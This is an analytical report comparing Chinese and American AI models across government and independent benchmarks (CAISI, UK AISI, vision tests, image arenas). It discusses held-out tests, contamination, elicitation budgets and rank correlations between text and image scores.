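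Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model trails its rival by 5 points on average over a large set of tests, and the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. If its developer publishes only the half of the results that compare best with the rival's, the model will seem to lead by about 1.4 points on average, although every published number is correct.

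A held-out test, whose questions nobody has published, prevents memorising and looking up answers. It also makes tuning harder, because developers can't check their progress against the test. Developers can still train on the same general kind of task, and the tester can still choose tasks that suit one side.

Keeping questions secret is also harder with closed models. In its July evaluation, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never received the questions. It accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so those companies could, at least in theory, have seen the questions.

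### CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI held out two of its nine benchmarks. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether models can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of abstract reasoning puzzles. CAISI used a "semi-private" set of these puzzles, which a few outside organisations may have seen.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
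|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
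| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Rating | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

None of the nine tests involved photographs or speech. V4 couldn't have taken such tests anyway, because DeepSeek lists text as its only modality.

Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above V4, which means its odds of solving a task are about three times V4's, compared with about 14 times for GPT-5.5, which is rated 460 points above V4. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time.

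The hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 account for nearly all of V4's deficit. On these three tests V4 averaged 41%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. On the other six it averaged 88%, compared with 87% for Opus 4.6 and 92% for GPT-5.5.

The weighting increases the effect of those three tests. CAISI weighted each domain equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each in this group of nine. The three tests therefore carry half the group's weight, compared with a third in a simple average. Their exact influence on V4's rating may differ because the full calculation used 16 benchmarks.

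Random error is a smaller problem than the choice of tests. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before GPT-5.5, so the American frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month over that period. V4's margin of error, 28 points, equals about two weeks of progress at that pace.

### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. The Next Web called this candour unusual in *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*, since developers normally emphasise comparisons their new model wins.

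DeepSeek's estimate comes from reasoning tests, on which it found V4 better than GPT-5.2 and slightly worse than GPT-5.4. Measured from the release dates of those two models, V4's lag is about seven weeks to four and a half months. If anything, DeepSeek was cautious in the range it stated.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports scores for both V4 and Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks, including 13 on which V4 trails. Nine of those deficits are smaller than three points, which is why CAISI read the results as showing that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. DeepSeek's published scores therefore make V4 look closer to the frontier than DeepSeek itself said it was.

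DeepSeek also has private tests, which gave a less flattering result. In an internal evaluation of agent tasks, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. If V4 was still slightly below Opus 4.5, it lagged by at least five months on those tasks, which is compatible with DeepSeek's range and not far from CAISI's figure.

Only two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, appear in both sets of results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score of 90%. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix reported faults in real software, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. V4's larger drop could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that the test conditions affected V4 more than Opus 4.6.

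### Whether secrecy explains the three large gaps

DeepSeek may have trained V4 for public tests, which would explain why it does well on them but badly on the two held-out tests, which DeepSeek couldn't train for. The hacking test, CTF-Archive, fits this explanation less well because CAISI describes it as a public benchmark. DeepSeek's report didn't include CTF-Archive, however, so DeepSeek may not have tuned for it. V4's score on it is also less certain than the others, since CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

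Test difficulty alone doesn't explain why V4 is 15 points behind Opus 4.6. V4 was close to the leaders on tests that were too easy to separate them, but *DeepSeek-V4* also reports no large deficit to Opus 4.6 on hard public tests. On Apex, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, V4 scored 38% and Opus 4.6 scored 35%. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of many software tools, V4 scored 52% and Opus 4.6 scored 47%.

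The gap also seems to depend on the skill tested. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on eight established benchmarks, including GPQA and Cybench. It scored 93% on one set of school-competition mathematics problems, against 92% for GPT-5, but 40% on Cybench, which tests hacking, against 74%. This difference between skills appeared in an evaluation that didn't use PortBench or ARC-AGI-2.

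A similar disagreement arose over Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 only 19 days before GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench in CAISI's tests, and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, but the two models were within a point of each other on GPQA.

The evidence from PortBench is more convincing because two Chinese developers showed the same pattern. It would be stronger still if PortBench also had a public set of tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If V4 did much better on the public set, contamination or tuning would be the obvious explanation. When PortBench is compared with a different public test, V4's lower score could be due either to the tasks being secret or to V4 being weaker at that kind of task.

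### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result. In February, CAISI (2026) said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions of AI evaluation. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI probably had a political agenda. It also noted that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, whereas Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady one. That index gives much more weight to coding and agent tasks and much less to hacking, so the two trends could differ even if CAISI were unbiased.

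As precautions, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced a published score to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on most tests. However, its chart comparing the two sets of benchmarks leaves out the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 did well. This exaggerates the contrast, though CAISI's overall rating does include those tests.

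A set of tests chosen in advance can still change from one report to the next. In July, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a second hacking test. GLM-5.2 scored within three points of V4 on seven of the eight tests they shared, and seven points higher on the other. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, an American model six months older, after matching V4 to one eight months older. Dropping ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 had done worst, may explain part of the narrower gap.

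Outsiders can't check whether PortBench is a fair test, because CAISI hasn't published its tasks. In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description, which would help, but publishing the tasks themselves would end their secrecy. This concern applies less to ARC-AGI-2, because an outside foundation wrote its puzzles. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 16 on PortBench.

Another objection is that the test conditions may have suited American models better. Scores can depend heavily on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that get the best performance out of a model. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. The leading models differ by only a few points on those tests, so leaving out the prompt could have created most of a gap between them.

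Developers know their own models best and can give them more help. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek gave the top mode of V4 Pro a special mathematics prompt that asked for a rigorous proof as well as an answer. DeepSeek's agent tests allowed 500 steps and up to 512,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) of context.

CAISI limited the total amount of work instead. On SWE-Bench Verified each model had 500,000 "weighted tokens" per task, and on PortBench and the hacking challenges it had a million. As CAISI defines them,

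weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is large because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and sends 8 million input tokens in total uses 506,000 weighted tokens, just over the SWE-Bench limit. A model that reasons longer reaches the limit in fewer steps. A limit in dollars would have suited DeepSeek better, because its tokens are cheap.

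There is no settled standard for such choices. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

The SWE-Bench results give a rough idea of how much the test conditions could have lowered V4's scores. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 0.2 points in DeepSeek's results and by 5 points in CAISI's. Even if the conditions also lowered its PortBench score by 5 points, adding those back would leave it 11 points behind Opus 4.6. CAISI doesn't list an agent budget for ARC-AGI-2, so the token limits probably don't explain the gap on that benchmark either. Poor elicitation may have lengthened the eight-month lag, but it's unlikely to have produced all of it.

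The result also applies to a version that DeepSeek has since replaced. According to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, an official release replaced the preview in August and was better at agent tasks. DeepSeek originally reported a score of 38% for V4 Pro on the Apex problems, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, reports 65%. The May rating of 800 may therefore be too low for the current model.

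### British and American tests of hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a partial check on CAISI because it belongs to a different government and uses its own tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

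On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. The agreement between the two institutes makes it less likely that an odd choice of tasks by one of them produced the result, but it doesn't remove all suspicion of bias, because they work together and their governments are allies.

The lag was longer on a simulated attack on a company network, which requires many steps in sequence. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier in hacking even at release. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than narrow tasks. The institute also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it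 couldn't keep a long plan going.

UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its methods to them. The limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt doesn't seem to have mattered, at least on the narrow tasks. When the institute raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

Kimi K3 was the next Chinese model to undergo government testing. On average it reached step 17 of the network attack, well short of the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models in earlier tests did so in six and seven out of ten.

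The institutes also used ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks measure how far a model can get toward turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench is public, so this gap is more evidence that Chinese models trail by different amounts in different skills, whether or not the questions are secret. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general tasks.

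Kimi K3's overall hacking rating is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' ratings combine several kinds of task. UK AISI and CAISI therefore give it a wider margin of error and call the results preliminary. Some critics argued online that Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it probably hit the limit of 100 million per attempt on the simulated network attack. Others replied that every model does better with more tokens. The limit can't account for the ExploitBench result, because that test didn't use the simulated network.

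The American models also ran without the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. This is the right comparison for measuring what each country's labs can build, but it overstates the advantage for customers using the public American versions, which may refuse the work.

### Private benchmarks across many models

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are only two tests, but an analysis posted on a web forum in 2026 compared open and closed models on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. It put the best open models eight to ten months behind closed models on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. The results since July 2024 were almost the same for Chinese open models alone.

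For each benchmark, the analysis set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when a closed model first passed each one and how long an open model took to follow. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, so each threshold counted as a gap of 4.3 months. The analysis used about 110 such crossings.

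The authors suspect that developers of open models filter benchmark questions out of their training data less thoroughly, tune their models to public tests, or do both. The difference between the private and public estimates resembles the disagreement over V4. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the low end of the range for private tests, and DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months overlaps the range for public tests. Kimi K3's weak result on FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly unpublished, also fits this pattern.

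The public and private benchmarks in the analysis test different things. The public ones include older school and university exams, while the private ones include abstract puzzles, trick questions and unusual machine-learning problems. Reasoning had the longest lag of any category, but all three of its benchmarks were private, so the data can't show whether the lag came from the reasoning tasks or from the tests being private.

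Several other weaknesses would make the gap on private tests look too long. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and this can degrade a model's performance without anyone noticing. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and the ARC tests have passed through the servers of closed-model developers. If either helped a closed model reach a threshold early, it lengthened the measured lag. The public tests had problems too, because some of the older scores came from the developers themselves.

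These errors may not be large enough to remove the difference between four to six months and eight to ten. But it's safer to treat it as a difference between two groups of tests than as a measure of how much secrecy changes a score. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data, put the gap for open models at four to eight months, which overlaps both groups.

### Whether Chinese developers exaggerate more

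DeepSeek and Z.ai both described their models more favourably than CAISI did. American developers may do the same, in which case the bias will partly cancel out when both sides' scores are self-reported.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 scores that developers had published with independent results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. This excess did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers (p = 0.29).

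This doesn't suggest that Chinese developers are unusually dishonest about their scores, though 194 pairs spread over 15 benchmarks may be too few to reveal a modest difference in reliability between the two groups. V4's drop of almost seven points on SWE-Bench Verified was close to the average for all developers.

The comparison also can't detect contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to public questions, an independent tester who uses the same questions will get the same inflated score. SPAR's five points therefore reflect differences such as better prompts, larger budgets and selective reporting. Chinese models could be more contaminated than American ones even if both groups of developers overstated their results by five points.

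Comparisons that mix developers' scores with independent ones are the most misleading. If a Chinese model truly trails its American rival by six points, comparing its developer's score with an independent score for the rival would on average make the gap look like one point. Even when a developer reports both scores, small differences are weak evidence. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reported a score of 74.2% for DeepSeek's new small model on a coding test called Deep-SWE, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those leads are far smaller than the usual difference between a developer's score and an outsider's, so they can't establish which model is better at coding.

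## Tests of image understanding, and whether text scores predict them

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 35 results for the model, 12 of them from vision tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on all 12 vision results and on 18 of the other 23. Against Claude Fable 5, it won three and tied one of the 12 vision results, and won nine of the other 23. Kimi K3 therefore did better on images than elsewhere against Opus 4.8 but worse against Fable 5, so these results don't settle whether it is better at images or at text.

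The 12 results come from only eight tests, since Moonshot scored four of them twice, with and without letting the models run Python code. Moonshot also wrote two of the eight tests.

### What the tests contain

Image understanding covers several skills, and most tests focus on one or two. CharXiv has questions about charts from scientific papers. OmniDocBench measures how accurately a model converts document pages into text, and MathVision consists of mathematics problems with diagrams. In VPCT, a test of spatial reasoning, the model looks at a drawing and predicts where a ball will roll. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer by looking at its screen. Moonshot AI's *Measuring Atomic World Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes WorldVQA, which tests whether a model can name what it sees, such as an animal or a brand, separately from whether it can reason about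 it.

When HKU Business School (2026) tested 28 models in Chinese, analysis and reasoning accounted for most of the differences in the ranking. Scores for perception, which includes reading text and recognising objects, were high and close together. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, and models from the Chinese labs ByteDance and StepFun were also in the top group.

MMMU-Pro, the best-known test of reasoning about images, has exam questions in 30 subjects. Vals AI, which tests models independently, gives a sample question in *MMMU Pro* (2026). The model has to choose the event that best explains a trend shown in an image. The options are migration to Central Asia, disease spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions, and famine after crop failures. The question is a test of both image reading and historical knowledge, but a model that couldn't see the image could still work out the period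 and region from the options and pick the most likely event.

### Questions that don't need the image

Questions that a model can answer from their text alone raise scores on image tests and make differences in vision look smaller. Suppose these questions make up 30% of a test, and every question has four options. A model that ignored the images would get that 30% right and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, for a score of 47.5%. If two models both got that 30% right, and answered 50% and 70% of the remaining questions correctly, they would score 65% and 79%, so a 20-point difference on the questions that need the image would become a 14-point difference in the overall score.

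MMMU-Pro is a revision of an older test, MMMU, meant to keep models from answering questions without using the images. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues removed the questions that text-only models could answer, added more answer options, and made a version in which the question is part of the image. Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on MMMU.

Other benchmarks still differ in how much they depend on the image. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a statistical method to estimate how much of a model's answer comes from the text alone and how much from combining text and image. It tested 20 models on six benchmarks and found that some benchmarks depended mainly on the text and others mainly on the combination. A lab with a strong language model would do well on the first kind even if its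 models were poor at understanding images, which would make text scores look like better predictors of image understanding than they are.

Tools also distort comparisons. A model that can run Python can crop and enlarge part of an image, or do its calculations in code. In Moonshot's results for CharXiv, Python raised Opus 4.8's score by 9.4 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.5, which reversed their order. On MMMU-Pro, Kimi K3 was 0.4 points ahead of Fable 5 without Python and 3.1 behind with it. Scores without tools are closer to measuring the model's own image understanding, while customers would get something closer to the scores with tools. If only one of two models has tools, the gap between their scores doesn't measure the difference in either.

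### Scores of Chinese and American models

The table shows percentages for Kimi K3 and its main American rivals in July 2026. The OSWorld 2.0 scores come from the later model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Test | Reported by | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Vals AI | 88.2 | 89.3 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| MMMU-Pro, official format | Moonshot | 81.6 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 78.9 |
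| MMMU-Pro with Python | Moonshot | 83.4 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| CharXiv | Moonshot | 84.8 | 88.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |
| CharXiv with Python | Moonshot | 91.3 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| OmniDocBench | Moonshot | 91.1 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| WorldVQA | Moonshot | 51.0 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 39.1 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Moonshot | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

The MMMU-Pro scores that Moonshot and Vals AI measured without tools differ by about six to eight points, probably because Vals AI used four answer options, which undoes one of the changes that made MMMU-Pro harder. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 in Moonshot's run and slightly lower in Vals AI's. Vals AI puts the standard deviation of its scores at about one point, so neither result shows which model is better.

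MMMU-Pro has also become too easy for the best models. Vals AI stopped running it on new releases in September, when Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.6%. The best Chinese models were Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, with 88.2% and 88.0%. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon as the leaders in late November, both with 89%.

Kimi K3 did far worse on a set of tests from Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision software. The tests cover six kinds of task, including finding objects, reading text and reasoning about images. Roboflow's *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3* ranks GPT-6 Astra first of 53 models, with an average of 86.6%, and Kimi K3 31st, with 66.5%. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Kimi K3* gives Fable 5.1 an average of 81.3%. Both American models are newer than Kimi K3, but two months of progress is unlikely to explain gaps of 15 and 20 points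 when the gap on MMMU-Pro was two or three. The largest difference was in reasoning, where Kimi K3 scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Astra 87.2%. Kimi K3 may have done so much better on MMMU-Pro because its exam questions test subject knowledge as well as image understanding.

In Arena's Vision Arena, voters compare answers to questions about images without knowing which models wrote them. These are the best ratings that Arena (2026) listed for each lab on 13 March, next to the Arena text ratings that Stanford HAI (2026) reported for the same month.

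| Lab | Best vision rating | Best text rating |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,288 ± 8 | 1,494 |
| OpenAI | 1,278 ± 13 | 1,481 |
| ByteDance | 1,254 ± 12 | not listed |
| Moonshot AI | 1,245 ± 10 | not listed |
| Alibaba | 1,239 ± 11 | 1,449 |
| Anthropic | 1,208 ± 16 | 1,503 |
| xAI | 1,182 ± 8 | 1,495 |

Gaps between labs can be compared across the text and image rankings, although the scores themselves can't. Google led Alibaba by 45 points on text and 49 on images, which means winning 56% and 57% of comparisons. For these two labs, the text gap would have predicted the image gap almost exactly. Text seems to be a poor predictor for Anthropic, which was first on text but 80 points behind Google on images. However, the February copy of the vision ranking in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which names the models, has no Anthropic model newer than Claude 4, released in May 2025.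 The age of the models could explain most of Anthropic's drop.

The March ranking is out of date. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-Max have joined the Vision Arena since then. Arena also found that some of its votes were biased towards the model on the left of the screen and towards models from the same company as the earlier answers in a conversation. It began correcting for both biases in May.

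### Rank correlation

A better way to find out whether text scores predict image scores is to compare many models at once. Rank correlation does this by ordering the models on each test and measuring how well the two orders agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation equals 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It uses only the order, so it doesn't matter that a point means more on one test than on another.

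Vals AI's results allow this calculation for current models. Its *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026) covers finance, coding and education, with about three-quarters of the weight on text and code and the rest on tasks with images, such as grading handwritten mathematics. Thirty models appear in both the August 2026 index and the MMMU-Pro results.

Two of the 30 have implausible image scores. Grok 4.5 scored 62% on MMMU-Pro although the older Grok 4.3 scored 83%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 46%. A third model, which isn't in the index, scored 23%, less than it would have got by guessing. Technical failures are the likeliest explanation. Without Grok 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the squared rank differences of the remaining 28 models add up to 1,239, so

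ρ = 1 − (6 × 1,239) / (28 × 783) = 0.66

Including the two suspect scores barely changes the result. A model's place on the index is a useful but rough guide to its place on MMMU-Pro. The true correlation between text and vision may be lower, because a quarter of the index involves images.

This is close to what Epoch AI found for benchmarks in general. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) had earlier compared Arena's text and vision rankings and also found that they mostly agreed.

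### Which labs do better on images than their text scores predict

A correlation describes the models as a group, but the exceptions matter more for comparing labs. The residual method finds them by fitting a straight line that predicts each model's image score from its text score. The residual is the actual image score minus the predicted one. A positive residual means the model does better on images than other models with similar text scores.

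For the 28 models, the best-fitting line is

MMMU-Pro score = 70.9 + 0.233 × index score

| Model | Index | MMMU-Pro | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.2 | 89.3 | 88.1 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.9 | 89.9 | 88.1 | +1.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.4 | 88.2 | 88.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6 | 88.8 | 87.8 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.8 | 83.0 | 86.9 | −3.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.4 | 88.0 | 86.1 | +1.9 |
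| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.1 | 88.4 | 86.0 | +2.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.8 | −3.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.4 | 86.3 | 84.0 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1 | 88.2 | 83.9 | +4.3 |

Google stands out most, with all five of its models above the line by an average of 3.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 17 points behind Kimi K3 on the index but level with it on MMMU-Pro. Google also had four of the top five places on the Vision Arena in March. But scaling01 found in July that Google had fallen behind the Chinese labs on Artificial Analysis's text index.

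Chinese labs as a group show no sign of being weaker on images than their text scores predict. The six Chinese models average 0.2 points below the line. Moonshot's two models and Alibaba's two are above it, while the models from MiniMax and Xiaomi are more than three points below. The differences among Chinese labs are much larger than the difference between the two countries.

These residuals reflect more than vision. Much of the index consists of long tasks done with tools, while MMMU-Pro consists of exam questions, so a model that was good at exams but poor at using tools would also be above the line. This could explain part of Google's advantage. The choice of image test also matters. Kimi K3 is almost exactly on the line for MMMU-Pro, but it ranks 31st in Roboflow's tests, far lower than expected from its text scores.

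### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to explain scores on many tests with a few underlying abilities. ECI assumes there is only one. If that were right, a lab that led on text would also lead on images, apart from random error.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The largest component explained about half of the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. VPCT and VideoMME, the image and video tests that appear in the second component, are not among the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of the weight in the first. The general component therefore reflects performance on text and code more than on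 vision.

The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but poor at VideoMME, VPCT and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests this reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents.

The large general component could mean that a single ability governs performance on all these tasks, or that developers work on every skill separately but at the same time, so that all the scores rise together. In the second case, a lab that neglected images would fall behind on them even if its text scores kept rising. Epoch AI considers the pattern in the Claude models weak evidence for the second explanation. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had the two best MMMU-Pro scores among the 28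 models, which suggests that the earlier weakness wasn't permanent.

The way developers build these models gives some support to both explanations. Most of a model that reads images is usually a language model. Kimi K3's image encoder, the part that converts a picture into a form the rest of the model can use, has 401 million of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or 0.014%. Improvements to the language model should therefore help with both text and images. But *What Transfers from Text to Vision*, published in August 2026, predicts image performance from two separate inputs, the language model's text scores and the amount of image training data. Two labs with equally good language models could therefore differ on images because one had trained on more of them.

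Other analyses have found different numbers of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* describes two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability. An analysis posted on a web forum in 2026 fitted four abilities to a larger set of benchmarks and predicted missing scores much better than a single ability did. None of the four was vision, and VPCT, whose questions are pictures, was grouped with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. But only 6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and the analysis needed extra assumptions to reach a stable answer.

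### Why the correlation is weaker among the leaders

A high correlation across all models can hide large differences among the best few. Suppose a model's image score equals its general ability plus an independent amount that depends on how much its developer worked on images. If general ability has a standard deviation of G across the models, and the image-specific part has one of V, the correlation between general ability and image score is

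r = G / √(G² + V²)

In a group that runs from old, small models to the newest flagships, the spread in general ability (G) might be 10 points and the spread in image-specific ability (V) 3 points, which gives a correlation of 0.96 between text and image scores. Among the leading models alone, G might be only 2 points. If V is still 3, the correlation falls to 0.55 because the image-specific differences are now larger than the differences in general ability.

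Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. METR's time-horizon scores cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Tests that cover only recent models can more easily rank them differently.

Vals AI's results show the same pattern. The rank correlation is 0.66 across all 28 models, but 0.41 within both the top 14 and the bottom 14 by index score. Correlations in such small groups are unstable (it is 0.72 for the top ten alone), so the exact figures don't mean much. The residuals are more informative, because image scores typically differ from the line's prediction by about three points, while the four models with the highest index scores are within two points of one another on MMMU-Pro. Text scores can therefore separate a flagship from a small or old model, but they can't reliably predict how flagships rank on images.

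A lag measured on text predicts the lag on images even less reliably. On Vals AI's index, Kimi K3 falls between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which gives a lag of 37 to 49 days, the same as on Artificial Analysis's index. On MMMU-Pro, it falls between Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, which gives a lag of about five to seven months. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead by only 0.06 points. If Kimi K3 had answered five more of the roughly 1,700 questions correctly, the first American model above it would have been Fable 5, and the low end of the range would have been 37 days.

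## Blind votes on generated images

A request for a picture has no single right answer, so testers compare image generators mainly by asking people which of two pictures they prefer. OpenAI led these votes in autumn 2026. Its best model would have won about 73% of votes against the best Chinese model on Arena, and about 65% on Artificial Analysis's ranking. For editing existing pictures, the figure was about 61%.

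### How an image arena works

*GenAI Arena*, by Jiang, Ku and colleagues, describes an early site of this kind. A user types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models each generate a picture from it. The user sees the pictures side by side without the models' names and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad". The vote doesn't count if a model's name has been revealed. Editing works the same way, except that both models also receive a picture to change. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* defines editing as making a specific change while leaving the rest of the picture alone.

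Chess ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. Image arenas avoid this by fitting the ratings to all the votes at once. If W_ij is the number of times model i beat model j, and P_ij is the probability of that result under the rating formula, the fitted ratings are those that maximise

Σ W_ij log P_ij

A tie counts as half a win for each model. The fit also ranks models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A is 100 points above B and 200 above C, so A should beat C in 76% of votes.

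The margin of error depends mostly on the number of votes. For a model that meets opponents of about its own strength, the 95% margin is roughly 680/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That is about 7 points for 10,000 votes, and halving it takes four times as many votes. The margin covers only random variation in the votes, so it would be the same if all the voters shared an unusual taste. Artificial Analysis says its margins may be slightly too narrow because it calculates them as if votes from the same person or on the same prompt were independent.

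### Standings in autumn 2026

The table shows each main lab's best rating. The first column of ratings comes from Arena's overall table in about mid-November. The other two come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and *Image Editing Leaderboard* in about late September. Each column has its own scale, so only gaps within a column are meaningful. SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI.

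| Lab | Country | Arena, generation | Artificial Analysis, generation | Artificial Analysis, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 1,428 ± 5 | 1,195 ± 9 | 1,181 ± 8 |
| Microsoft | US | 1,387 ± 12 | 1,148 ± 10 | 1,135 ± 8 |
| Google | US | 1,328 ± 9 | 1,124 ± 8 | 1,108 ± 8 |
| SpaceXAI | US | 1,318 ± 7 | 1,153 ± 11 | 1,106 ± 9 |
| Meta | US | 1,266 ± 4 | 1,112 ± 10 | 1,117 ± 8 |
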